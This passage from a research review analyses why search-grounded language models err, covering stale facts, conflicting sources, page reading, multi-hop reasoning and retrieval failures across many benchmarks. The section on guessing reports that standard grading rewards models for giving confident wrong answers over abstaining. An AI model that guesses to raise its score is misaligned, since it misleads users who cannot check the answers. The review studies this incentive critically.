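Grounded models make few errors on changed facts, but they make more when the questions are harder. *LiveSearch* (2026) tests models on financial values that keep changing, such as the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive's shares. The answer to the same question changes from day to day, so a page that was correct on Monday can lead to an error on Tuesday. Six recent models with web search but no professional financial tools answered 71–77% of questions correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 76.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored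 74.5%. This narrow range hints that much of the difficulty lies in what is available on the open web, although overall accuracy can't distinguish errors caused by missing pages from those caused by misreading.

Models also stop searching too early. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search restricted to PayPal's own site, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had replaced him in March. With OpenAI's own search, Luna answered from the short previews in the result list, without opening a page, 53.6% of the time.

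In the tests with fixed results, answers based on previews alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. That comparison doesn't prove that opening the page helps, since models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others. A smaller experiment with 50 claims about athletes' clubs is better evidence. Every claim named the player's former club, and the researchers varied what the model had to go on:

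| Outdated claims accepted | No evidence | List of search results | Player's page in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Giving the first two models the page almost eliminated the error. All 14 of gemma's mistakes with the result list came when it had opened no pages. Most of these count as search errors here, because the search engine had found the page but its full text never reached the model. Some are reading errors, since the previews in this domain contained the current club for 72% of players and the old one for 70%.

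Oddly, the small model in the last row, qwen3-8b, accepted more outdated claims with evidence than without it, so search turned some right verdicts into wrong ones. Perhaps the model had memorized still older clubs and therefore rejected the claims for the wrong reason when it had no evidence.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A failed search does no great harm if the model then admits that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this, and the argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs w points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p − w(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays whenever

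p > w / (1 + w)

Most tests set w, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, which makes any guess worthwhile. With w = 1, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 50%, and with w = 3, only if it is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test's instructions so that a model can set its confidence threshold accordingly.

The choice of w can reverse a ranking. In Wizwand's closed-book SimpleQA figures, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. Plain accuracy favours o4-mini by two points, but subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The second measure seems much closer to how useful each model would be to someone who couldn't check the answers.

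Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. On the FACTS search test, o3 was slightly more accurate than Claude 4.5 Opus, at 74.8% to 73.2%. But o3 declined only 7.3% of the questions, while Claude declined 16.9%, so o3 answered about 18% wrong and Claude about 10%.

Retrieved text can encourage guessing. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the retrieved text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. The effect was strongest in Gemma, a smaller model, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. Text on the right topic apparently led Gemma to answer more often, even when the text lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

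Those models date from 2024, and there have been signs of change since. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, models without search scored 19–39% on questions beyond their knowledge, largely because they frequently abstained. Some developers have also changed how they score models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the company's main measure on closed-book factual tests is right answers minus wrong ones. Progress isn't steady, however. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on such questions and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

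### Conflicting evidence

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even when its input contains the current one. Walters and colleagues looked inside three open-weight models as this happened. Each prompt stated a footballer's former club as a known fact, then included the player's current Wikipedia page, which named the new club. At every layer, the researchers estimated how strongly the model favoured each club as its next words.

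When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club took the lead in the upper layers and kept it. When it failed, the new club led for a while, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The same reversal appeared in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b's failures the old club led throughout. So the page had some influence even in the failures, but too little to displace the outdated answer. The prompt itself presented the old club as correct, so the page conflicted with the prompt as well as with the model's memory. The researchers did not intervene on the layers to test whether this pattern causes the error.

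Sources can also disagree. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such cases. Each question has a single short answer, but a web search returns either a mix of right and misleading answers or no right answer at all. Researchers revised the questions until several models failed repeatedly. The hardest 111 questions form Seal-0. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Llama 4 Scout failed each of these on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard contains these and 143 others. About 72% of Seal-Hard also requires joining facts, counting, calculating or reading a chart, so it tests more than looking up facts.

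Even here, search helped the strongest model tested, raising GPT-5's score at its highest reasoning setting from 15.3% to 43.2% on Seal-0 and from 37.8% to 63.8% on Seal-Hard. The questions were already public when these tests were run, so some may have been in the model's training data.

DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when it was given search results. Accuracy dropped from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, and from 24.3% to 9.9% on those whose answers change over several years. On questions about fast-changing facts, it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Misleading pages seem to have displaced answers the model knew. However, a program pasted Google results into the prompt instead of letting the model run its own searches. That method didn't help GPT-4.1 either, which scored 15.0% without search and 14.6% with pasted results. ChatGPT's built-in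 search raised GPT-4.1's score to 20.5%, so the search method seems to matter about as much as whether a model uses search at all.

One might expect a model to sort out conflicting sources if it reasons for longer. Pham and colleagues tested this on Seal-0 by varying the reasoning setting:

| Correct on Seal-0 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
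| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

They conclude that longer reasoning brings no reliable gain, and suggest that it may amplify misleading text. The first claim is better supported than the second, because o4-mini's decline from seven right answers to six and then five, out of 111 questions, could easily be chance.

On Seal-Hard, o3 did worse when the search results contained no right answer (30.0%) than when they mixed right and wrong answers (34.7%). Much of the difficulty remains even without conflicting results. Given only a document that supports the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% and o3-mini 56.7%. Five researchers who tried 50 of the questions averaged 38.8% with free use of Google, and 50.4% when given five pages, one of which held the answer. The questions were included because models failed them, so the scores show how badly models can do when sources conflict, but not how often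 ordinary users run into such conflicts.

### Reading the right page

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find the right page separately from how well they read it. People wrote 15,000 questions about real PDFs, a few of them over a thousand pages long, and marked the pages that contain each answer. Nine models answered 1,452 of these questions from images of the marked pages alone, from three pages chosen by a retriever, from the whole document, or with no document. Partly correct answers earned half a point.

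| Model | No document | Three retrieved pages | Gold pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

Documents add more than 50 points for most of these models, and every model does worse with retrieved pages than with gold ones. Sourati and colleagues split the questions by whether the retriever had found all the gold pages, leaving out questions about charts, whose documents have a single page. When the retriever had found them all, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored within 1.9 to 4.2 points of their gold-page scores. When it had missed at least one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower than with gold pages. Each model answered the same questions with retrieved and gold pages, so harder questions can't explain the difference. For these three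 models, most of the drop in score with retrieved pages comes from the retriever missing pages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points even with every gold page present, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The loss disappeared on the single-page chart documents, which suggests that neighbouring pages interfered. The retriever is unlikely to explain the loss. The Gemini models used a different one from the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-5.5 used the same one as Gemini and lost only 4.7 points overall.

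The evidence suggests that newer models may have largely solved one kind of reading error, confusion from extra pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, while the Claude 5.5 models and GPT-6 Astra are from late 2026. But these models also come from different companies, and the study includes no newer Gemini model, so age may not explain the difference. Giving a model the whole document is still risky for all but the best models. Compared with giving three retrieved pages, it raised scores by 2.8 to 4.3 points for the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, made no clear difference for GPT-5.5, and lowered scores for the other five.

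Even when given only the gold pages, the best model missed 18% of the available points, and tables were the hardest material for every model. On tables from financial reports, the nine models averaged 17.1% with retrieved pages and only 28.9% with gold pages. When the researchers added a typed copy of the tables to the gold pages, GPT-5.4's score on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The figures were already on the gold pages, so much of the failure was in reading them from the image. The typed copies also showed the model which tables were relevant, which must account for some of the gain, and many of the questions require a comparison or calculation as well as a value.

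Alder's and Birch's revenues would appear in this kind of table. If an assistant reads annual reports as page images, an accurate text copy of the tables may improve its answer more than a better search would.

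## Questions that need several facts combined

To say whether Alder or Birch has the older chief executive, a model needs to know who runs each company and when each of those people was born. It then has to compare the two birth dates. It can get this wrong even when given all four facts, for example by picking the later date. Multi-hop questions like this one are the usual way to test for errors that models make even when they have the facts.

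Yao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they introduced ReAct in 2022. They sorted a model's wrong answers by cause, both when it reasoned from memory and when it could search. Search removed the invented facts, and reasoning errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The result fits the common view, but the share of reasoning errors would rise even if search had no effect on reasoning, as the worked probability example showed.

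FRAMES, a 2024 set of multi-hop questions, allows a cleaner test because researchers can give the model the Wikipedia articles each question needs. This rules out missing documents as the cause of a wrong answer, but the model could still misread the articles, since it has to find a few relevant lines in several long texts.

### Documents, distractors and gold concepts

DeR², the test presented in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, also gives models the needed concepts without the documents. Doctoral students wrote its questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each question, they listed the concepts (theorems, formulas and methods) that a solution requires and collected papers containing them. They then added distractors and checked that no document contained the answer, so the model has to derive it.

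Fourteen models answered the questions under four conditions. The table gives the average scores and those of six of the models, in per cent.

| Model | No documents | Relevant documents and distractors | Relevant documents only | Gold concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 78.3 |
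| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 59.1 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| Average of 14 | 55.9 | 51.2 | 62.9 | 75.4 |

All fourteen models scored higher with only the relevant documents than with none. Adding distractors lowered scores by 11.7 points on average and left twelve models below their scores with no documents. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, gained more than 5 points from relevant documents and distractors together. Gemini 3 Pro gained 4.1 points from the relevant documents, then lost 14.6 when distractors were added.

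The evidence is mixed on whether newer models still have this problem. With the full set of documents, GPT-5.1 scored 2.8 points lower than with no documents, while its successor GPT-5.2 scored 5.3 points higher. Among Google's models, the loss grew from 2.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these models is from late 2026.

A formula from Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, puts such results on a common scale. It asks how much of the benefit of gold evidence a model still gets from a more realistic input:

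recovered share = (score with documents − score with nothing) / (score with gold evidence − score with nothing)

On the DeR² averages, relevant documents recover 7.0 of a possible 19.5 points, or 36%. With distractors, the figure is −24%, meaning the model does worse with the documents than without them.

Xia's formula requires the same instructions in every condition, but DeR² changes them. Without documents, the model is only told to solve the problem. With documents, it acts as an agent that lists the files, opens them one at a time and is told not to guess. Some of the drop from 55.9% to 51.2% may therefore come from the change of task. The comparison between the two document conditions is more reliable because they share a prompt. But a longer list of files gives the model more chances to open the wrong ones, so some of the 11.7-point gap may come from search errors.

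The paper's explanation is that documents can make a model abandon a workable approach from memory without building a new one on the evidence. One of its examples is a question about black holes with a matter field present in "bumblebee gravity", a variant of Einstein's theory. Given the full set of documents, Gemini 3 Pro found a paper with the solution for empty space and copied it. The right answer has an extra term for electric charge. The model seems to have missed that the conditions differ, which would be a reasoning error. It may also have lacked a premise, because the matter is identified as an electromagnetic field only in the concept list, not in the question.

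### How far to trust the DeR² scores

The question writers kept a question only if a model, such as DeepSeek-R1, failed it in all three tries without the concepts, and succeeded at least once and failed at least once in three tries with them. This selection lowers the scores without documents and keeps the gold-concept scores away from 100%. It is therefore part of the reason models still miss about a quarter of the available points with every concept supplied, so that figure can't be used to estimate how often models fail to combine ideas in general.

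The way questions were selected may also have lowered scores with documents. If the model answered correctly every time when given the concepts, the writers could retry the question with the full set of documents and keep it if the model then failed at least twice. Some questions were therefore included because a model had failed on them when given documents with distractors, though it is unclear how many.

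The scores also include partial credit. The grader, a Doubao model from ByteDance, gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with half credit for capturing the core idea, and factors in the quality of the reasoning. This may partly explain why models average 55.9% with no documents on questions chosen for their difficulty.

The documents were incomplete too. The software kept only the first and last 15,000 characters of any text longer than 30,000. That limit is roughly 5,000 words, so many theory papers would lose material from the middle, where the derivations tend to be. In the black hole example, Gemini 3 Pro's output included a note that the derivation was missing from its copy, and it used the formula from a later passage. When the cut removes a needed theorem, the result is a search error by the definition used here, although the document is counted as supplied in the benchmark.

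The gold concepts include reasoning as well as facts. One question asks how long a certain algorithm takes to learn part of a neural network. Its concept list describes the algorithm stage by stage and ends with the brute-force search that determines the running time, so a model given this list already has a good part of the reasoning. The 12.5-point gap between relevant documents and gold concepts therefore reflects the combined effects of finding, reading and inference.

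### Did reasoning errors fall?

For five of the models, the same Doubao model also compared wrong answers with the reference solution and labelled each with up to two causes. The table shows the average number of labels per model.

| | No documents | Documents and distractors | Relevant documents only | Gold concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 39 | 40 | 34 | 9 |
| Reasoning error | 39 | 40 | 37 | 8 |
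| All labels | 84 | 91 | 78 | 22 |
| Reasoning errors, as a share of labels | 46% | 44% | 48% | 39% |

Labelled reasoning errors fell by about four fifths when the models had the concepts. The counts aren't quite comparable, but if they were, this would be strong evidence against the claim that supplying knowledge leaves reasoning errors untouched. According to the paper, each column covers 50 wrong answers per model, and each answer has at least one label. The last column has only 22 labels, so it must cover fewer than 50 answers, between 11 and 22.

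If the full-set column does cover 50 wrong answers, 80% of them had a reasoning label. With gold concepts, the figure is between 39% and 78%, depending on how many answers had two labels. These five models lost about 51% of the points with the full set and 25% with the concepts. If we take those as failure rates, a rough estimate is that wrong answers with a reasoning label fell from about 41% of all questions to between 10% and 19%. Reasoning errors therefore probably fell by at least half.

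That result still doesn't show that facts alone improve reasoning, because the concept lists include steps of the solution. The error labels are also questionable. In one published example, DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the full concept list and asked to count the equations in an algebraic system. It made up a simple rule, added a few numbers and got 4 instead of 7. The published diagnosis is a lack of core concepts, but the model had those concepts in its input, so it either ignored them (a reading error) or failed to apply them (a reasoning error).

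Much of the trouble seems to come before the reasoning, since having the papers apparently did very little to bring the required concepts into the models' working. The Doubao model estimated what share of those concepts appeared in each model's working. The average was 28% whether the models had no documents, the relevant documents or the full set, and 69% when they had the concept list.

### Joining facts the model already knows

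Another way to study the joining of facts is to leave documents out and check that the model knows each fact. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built 967 multiple-choice questions that each take four steps. One asks which political party, in the home country of the author of *Candida*, was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose 3 people from 7. The steps are:

1. George Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
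2. His country was Ireland.
3. There are 35 ways to choose 3 people from 7.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, was Fine Gael.

The models answered both the full question and each of its steps separately. When a model got all four steps right, it answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time if it had to reply at once. The question has four options, so some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model picks at random when it fails to join the facts, a score of 60% means it joined them in only about 47% of cases.

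Letting the models write out their reasoning raised accuracy in this group by 21.9 points, to about 82%. This large gain in reasoning required no new outside information. It fits the theoretical result of Ravfogel and colleagues that chains of facts are hard to follow in a single pass and much easier with intermediate steps. On all 967 questions, written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49.2% to 70.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 55.4% to 73.1%.

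When a model had three of the four steps wrong, writing out the reasoning didn't help (−0.7 points). Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor. It implies that grounding and better reasoning complement each other, since a model with more of the facts benefits more from reasoning. This doesn't show that the facts make each inference more reliable, because better reasoning can change the final answer only when there are correct facts to combine. The same pattern would appear even if knowing facts and combining them were independent abilities.

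The study also tested how errors spread by having models continue either from the correct answers to earlier steps or from their own. At step 4, models answering at once were wrong 33.0% of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers, 4.7 points more than when they had the correct ones. Errors do accumulate, but most of the mistakes at step 4 occurred because that step was harder. GPT-5.4, answering at once, got 85–87% of the first three steps right and 66% of the fourth, even though each question included the answers to the steps before it. In the *Candida* example, step 4 combines a subtraction with a fairly obscure date, so a failure there could be an error of recall, arithmetic or both.

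### Errors that remain after a successful search

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to search Wikipedia, and tested it on three widely used sets of multi-hop questions. When a gold passage was among the three results of the first search, the model correctly answered 54.1% of the questions in HotpotQA, 54.6% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.2% in MuSiQue. Over all questions, the scores were 38.7%, 44.1% and 12.5%.

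So a good first search helps a lot, but about half of the answers are still wrong, or nearly three quarters on MuSiQue. Not all of these are reasoning errors. A multi-hop question usually needs more than one passage, and the search may find one but miss the others. Answers must also match the reference word for word, after minor clean-up, to be scored as correct.

Kim and colleagues mainly study how to train such a model. The common method rewards any correct final answer, even if the model got there by luck after a bad inference or a useless search. The researchers trained a second model to rate whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved text. A program then explored alternative next steps for each training question. Each step's score combined the second model's rating with the quality of the answers that followed, and the searching model learned to prefer steps with higher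 scores.

To isolate the effect of the judge, they compared this model with a version trained on final answers only, using 1,500 questions:

| | Final answers only | With step-level judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 447 | 474 |
| Right answers with a flawed step before them | 40.3% | 26.8% |
| Right answers with no flawed step (calculated) | 267 | 347 |

Accuracy rose by only 6%, while the number of correct answers with sound reasoning rose by 30%. Scoring only the answers would have missed most of this improvement. Both versions used the same retriever, so training can reduce some of the errors that remain after grounding.

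"Flawed" here includes vague or repeated searches as well as bad inferences, so the fall isn't purely a fall in reasoning errors. The model that labelled the training data, QwQ-32B, also labelled the results, which favours a system that learned from its judgments. When Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel a sample, the two models agreed on 91% of answers and 77% of searches but only 56% of the 50 reasoning steps, so the labels are least reliable for reasoning, which matters most here.

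Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, used a stricter test, counting a search as successful only if the model had read every paragraph needed to answer the question. They split the wrong answers into those where the search had succeeded and those where it had failed. The figures are percentages of 1,000 questions from each set.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
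| Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong with some evidence unread | 17.1 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong with all evidence read | 28.6 | 36.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, wrong with some evidence unread | 22.0 | 7.9 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, wrong with all evidence read | 19.2 | 26.5 | 17.9 |

With the same models and method, most failures on MuSiQue came from missing evidence, while most failures on 2WikiMultiHopQA happened when the model had all the evidence. Pool size may be part of the reason, since each MuSiQue question came with twenty paragraphs and questions in the other datasets came with ten, but the model could read at most six in each case. Some of the failures with full evidence are differences in wording between the answer and the reference. Haiku's answers on HotpotQA matched the reference exactly 54.3% of the time, but their average word-overlap score was 72.6 out of 100.

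Other failures are errors of inference. One question asks who was the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The text says that Humphrey's mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun, so Mary was his aunt. GPT-4.1 mini was given both facts but answered Eleanor. It made the same mistake in all five attempts, even though it wrote advice for itself after each of the first four.

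Diehl and Lim's remedy is to discard the model's notes, including its conclusions, when the search ends. A fresh call to the same model then receives only the question and the original text of the paragraphs. In a harder version of the test, with 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs to search, this raised the word-overlap score by 21.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.9 for Haiku, compared with the answer each model gave at the end of its search. Some of this gain may come from searches that ended without a usable answer, but the result still suggests that a model's own wrong conclusions can keep it from using evidence it has already found.

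They also tested whether missing evidence had caused the failures they attributed to it. When they added the missing paragraphs and asked again, 26.8% of those failures became exact matches, compared with 1.4% when they repeated the call without new text. Nearly three quarters still failed this strict standard with all the evidence present, so many of these questions evidently had a second problem besides missing evidence.

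### A case where search failures dominate

Results in accounting are very different. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) tests whether a model can explain why a company's payments don't match its bank records. The model chooses among 15 causes, such as a duplicate invoice or an invoice paid twice, or decides that nothing is wrong. The synthetic data consist of about 155,000 records in 14 tables. Because a program planted each fault, Ghawate knows which records an investigator would need to see.

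Those records are hard to find by their wording. An entry that ties a payment to an invoice can be decisive but share almost no text with either. A standard embedding search returned 40 records per case but found less than 1% of the required ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to reach a verdict, reported insufficient evidence in 428 of 439 cases and got 2.1% right. Ghawate then replaced the search with one that follows the recorded links from invoice to payment to ledger. The new search found 77.7% of the required records, and accuracy rose to 72.4% with the same model and prompt. A model can therefore seem to reason poorly because its search misses the records it needs.

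Of the cases that remained wrong, Ghawate attributes 95 to retrieval and 15 to reasoning with sufficient evidence. This looks like a ratio of more than six to one in favour of search as the culprit. The right answers change the picture (nine cases with technical faults are left out):

| Evidence | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 64 | 15 | 19% |
| Incomplete | 254 | 95 | 27% |

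The model gave 95 wrong verdicts when the evidence was incomplete and 15 when it was sufficient, mostly because the search rarely met the standard for sufficient evidence. Incomplete evidence was 4.4 times as common as sufficient evidence (349 cases against 79), while the model was only 1.4 times as likely to be wrong when the evidence was incomplete. Even when the search met the standard, the model gave a wrong verdict in almost one case in five.

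The 95 failures are also concentrated. Sixty-nine of them belong to three causes that the new search could not handle by design:

- A supplier's details had changed, and the rules limited how far the search could go through a supplier's history.
- The company's books had no entry for a bank transaction. A search that follows links can't follow one to a record that doesn't exist.
- Someone had matched a payment to the wrong bank transaction, and the rules forbade linking the two by amount or date.

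The model got none of these cases right, and they are search errors beyond reasonable doubt. Without them, 280 cases with incomplete evidence remain, and the model was wrong in 26 (9%), compared with 19% of the cases with sufficient evidence. More evidence presumably didn't make the model worse. The cases with sufficient evidence may have been harder, and the standard requires more records than the model needs to name the cause. An auditor may have good reasons to want all of those records, but a missing record is weak evidence that the search caused a particular wrong verdict.

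### What decides which kind dominates

The balance between factual and reasoning errors depends partly on how hard the evidence is to find and how much reasoning remains once it is found. Comparing the ages of two chief executives takes four facts and one easy comparison, so a wrong answer most likely comes from a missing or false fact. Ghawate's cases are similar, with evidence scattered over many tables and a short list of possible verdicts. DeR², by contrast, gives the model a few papers and asks for an answer that requires a derivation none of them contains. Better search should therefore help a great deal with tasks like the first two and less with tasks like DeR².

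The same failure can also count as a search error or a reasoning error, depending on the standard for available evidence. Ghawate uses a strict standard and attributes most failures to search. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, used a loose one to test 13 systems that answer questions about a user from long conversation histories. When the systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing, so Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using evidence, not finding it. But they count evidence as retrievable if a simple retriever could find the conversation containing the fact, even if the tested system never gave that conversation to its model. This report counts those failures as search errors.

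Their results do show how much harder it is to combine facts than to look one up. Near the end of the histories, HippoRAG-v2, one of the stronger systems, answered 45.4% of questions about the current state of a fact, but only 13.4% of questions about how a fact had changed over time, which require putting several conversations in order. Like most of the other systems, it used GPT-4o mini to write the answers, so a model from late 2026 might do considerably better.

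A third influence is the order in which researchers check for causes. Ghawate checks the evidence first and counts a reasoning failure only if the evidence was sufficient, so any bad inference from incomplete evidence counts as a retrieval failure. But an agent writes its own queries, and a reasoning error can make it search for the wrong thing. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model working on a question about television networks searched for NBC when it should have searched for CBS. It ran the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. The model never found the evidence it needed, but a better search engine would not have helped because the model was looking for the wrong network.

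*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. When the evidence is insufficient, the system examines the queries. It attributes the failure to the retriever if a sensible query found nothing, and to the model's reasoning if the query named the wrong thing, rested on an unsupported assumption or was too vague. If an attempt contains several errors, the system labels it by the earliest one.

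Each label leads to a different repair. For a retriever error, the system rewrites the query and fetches more documents. For a bad query, it replans from the point where the reasoning went wrong. If the evidence was already sufficient, it redoes only the reasoning. On failed attempts by a ReAct-style agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, these repairs fixed 21.8%, while running the agent again fixed 12.2%. The comparison covers only attempts already known to be wrong, and a system in use wouldn't know which attempts those were. The result does suggest that distinguishing failed searches from bad reasoning is useful in practice, although more than three quarters of the failures remained.

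## When retrieved text improves reasoning and when it impairs it

Better retrieval can correct an answer only by giving the model something it lacked. Textbooks and forums contain many proofs, worked solutions and advice on how to approach problems, so retrieval can supply inferences as well as facts, contrary to the common view. Until about 2025, however, most experiments suggested that models benefited little from such material.

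### Early evidence for the common view

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, gave small language models questions that require combining several short statements. For example, the answer to what type of body Phobos is, a moon, is supported by three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a planet, and moons orbit planets. A retriever that looks for text resembling the question easily finds the first statement but tends to miss the other two, which don't mention Phobos. Even when given the number of statements to retrieve, the best retriever found only 47% of the right ones.

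The models also made many errors with the statements they did receive. BehnamGhader and colleagues blame most of the failures on the retriever, which missed something in nearly 85% of cases. But even when the retriever had found everything needed, Flan-T5 answered only 34% of questions correctly, against 19% when at least one statement was missing. The scoring counted words shared with the reference answer, so it probably marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently. The main version of Flan-T5 in the study had only about 250 million parameters.

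Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, studied a different kind of retrieval, the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) language model. Here no documents enter the input. Instead, a program runs the model over a large collection of text in advance and stores two things for every position: the model's internal vector and the token that came next. When the model later writes an answer, the system repeats four steps for each token:

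1. The model computes its own probabilities for the next token, p_model.
2. The system finds the k stored vectors closest to the model's current one. Geng and colleagues set k to 1,600 or 2,048.
3. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, with a weight that shrinks exponentially with distance. The votes give a second set of probabilities, p_kNN.
4. The system mixes the two.

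p = λ × p_kNN + (1 − λ) × p_model

With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, this made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters better at predicting text similar to the stored collection, and often slightly better at simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. However, it mostly lowered their scores on reasoning tests. Llama-2 7B solved 14.8% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K on its own, 12.1% with a store of general text and 13.5% with a store of maths textbooks.

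In one such failure, the model had to count the instruments in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. Without retrieval, it correctly answered 11. The retrieved neighbours were from unrelated passages where a number came next, such as the total time of a delivery route, and they changed the answer to 10.

Geng and colleagues then made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama-3 8B's accuracy on the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA rose from 25.1% to only 49.9%, and they conclude that even perfect retrieval leaves reasoning limited. But accuracy also reached only 46.4% on Natural Questions, where most questions ask for one fact, so the limit isn't specific to reasoning. The result is also poor evidence about systems that place whole passages in the input, because in this method retrieved text, such as a textbook derivation, can affect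 the answer only by changing the probabilities of the next token.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and gave the model the full text of the three best passages for each question.

| Llama-2 7B | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
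| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1% | 77.0% | 12.9 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6% | 34.6% | 8.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 45.8% | 49.3% | 3.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6% | 39.4% | 2.8 |

Retrieval helped much more with trivia than with exams, as the common view predicts. Pythia, a weak family of models, stayed near random guessing on both exams even with retrieval, while the better-trained OLMo models improved. However, Shao and colleagues suggest that the gains on exams were small because their collection lacked the textbooks and medical literature that such questions call for. If so, the small gains don't show a limit on how much documents can help.

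### Passages that contain a method

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built CompactDS, a better text collection for retrieval that holds 380 billion words. They filtered the web text heavily and added educational material from PDFs, which web crawls often miss. A fast, approximate search picks candidate passages, a stronger embedding model reorders them, and the top three or ten, each 256 words long, go into the language model's input.

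For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported relative gains are 10% on MMLU, 33% on MMLU Pro (a harder version with ten options per question), 19% on MATH (competition problems) and 14% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions designed to resist web search). MMLU Pro rose from 39.8% to 53.1% and MATH from 46.9% to 55.9%. The GPQA gain is the least well supported. In the main set-up, the score rose from 29.9% to 32.4%, a relative gain of 8%, or about eleven more right answers out of 448, which could be chance.

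One of the MATH problems shows how a passage can do some of the reasoning. Michael rolls three dice, and the question asks for the probability of at least two 1s. A tempting solution is to choose two of the dice, which can be done in 3 ways, and multiply by 1/36 for both showing 1. This gives 18/216, which is wrong because it counts the roll with three 1s three times. The sound method splits "at least two" into "exactly two" and "exactly three" and adds the results:

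3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 15/216 + 1/216 = 16/216, or 2/27

A model can reason incorrectly even when it can state every fact involved. If its input includes a passage that solves a similar problem by splitting it into cases, the model can reuse that method instead of deriving it. It still has to identify that the method applies and put in the right numbers.

A little algebra shows when this pays. Suppose a solution takes n inferences, each right with probability s. A retrieved method replaces m of them, and with probability a the method fits the problem and the model applies it properly. If the model always follows the method, its chance of success changes from sⁿ to a × sⁿ⁻ᵐ, so the passage helps when

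a > sᵐ

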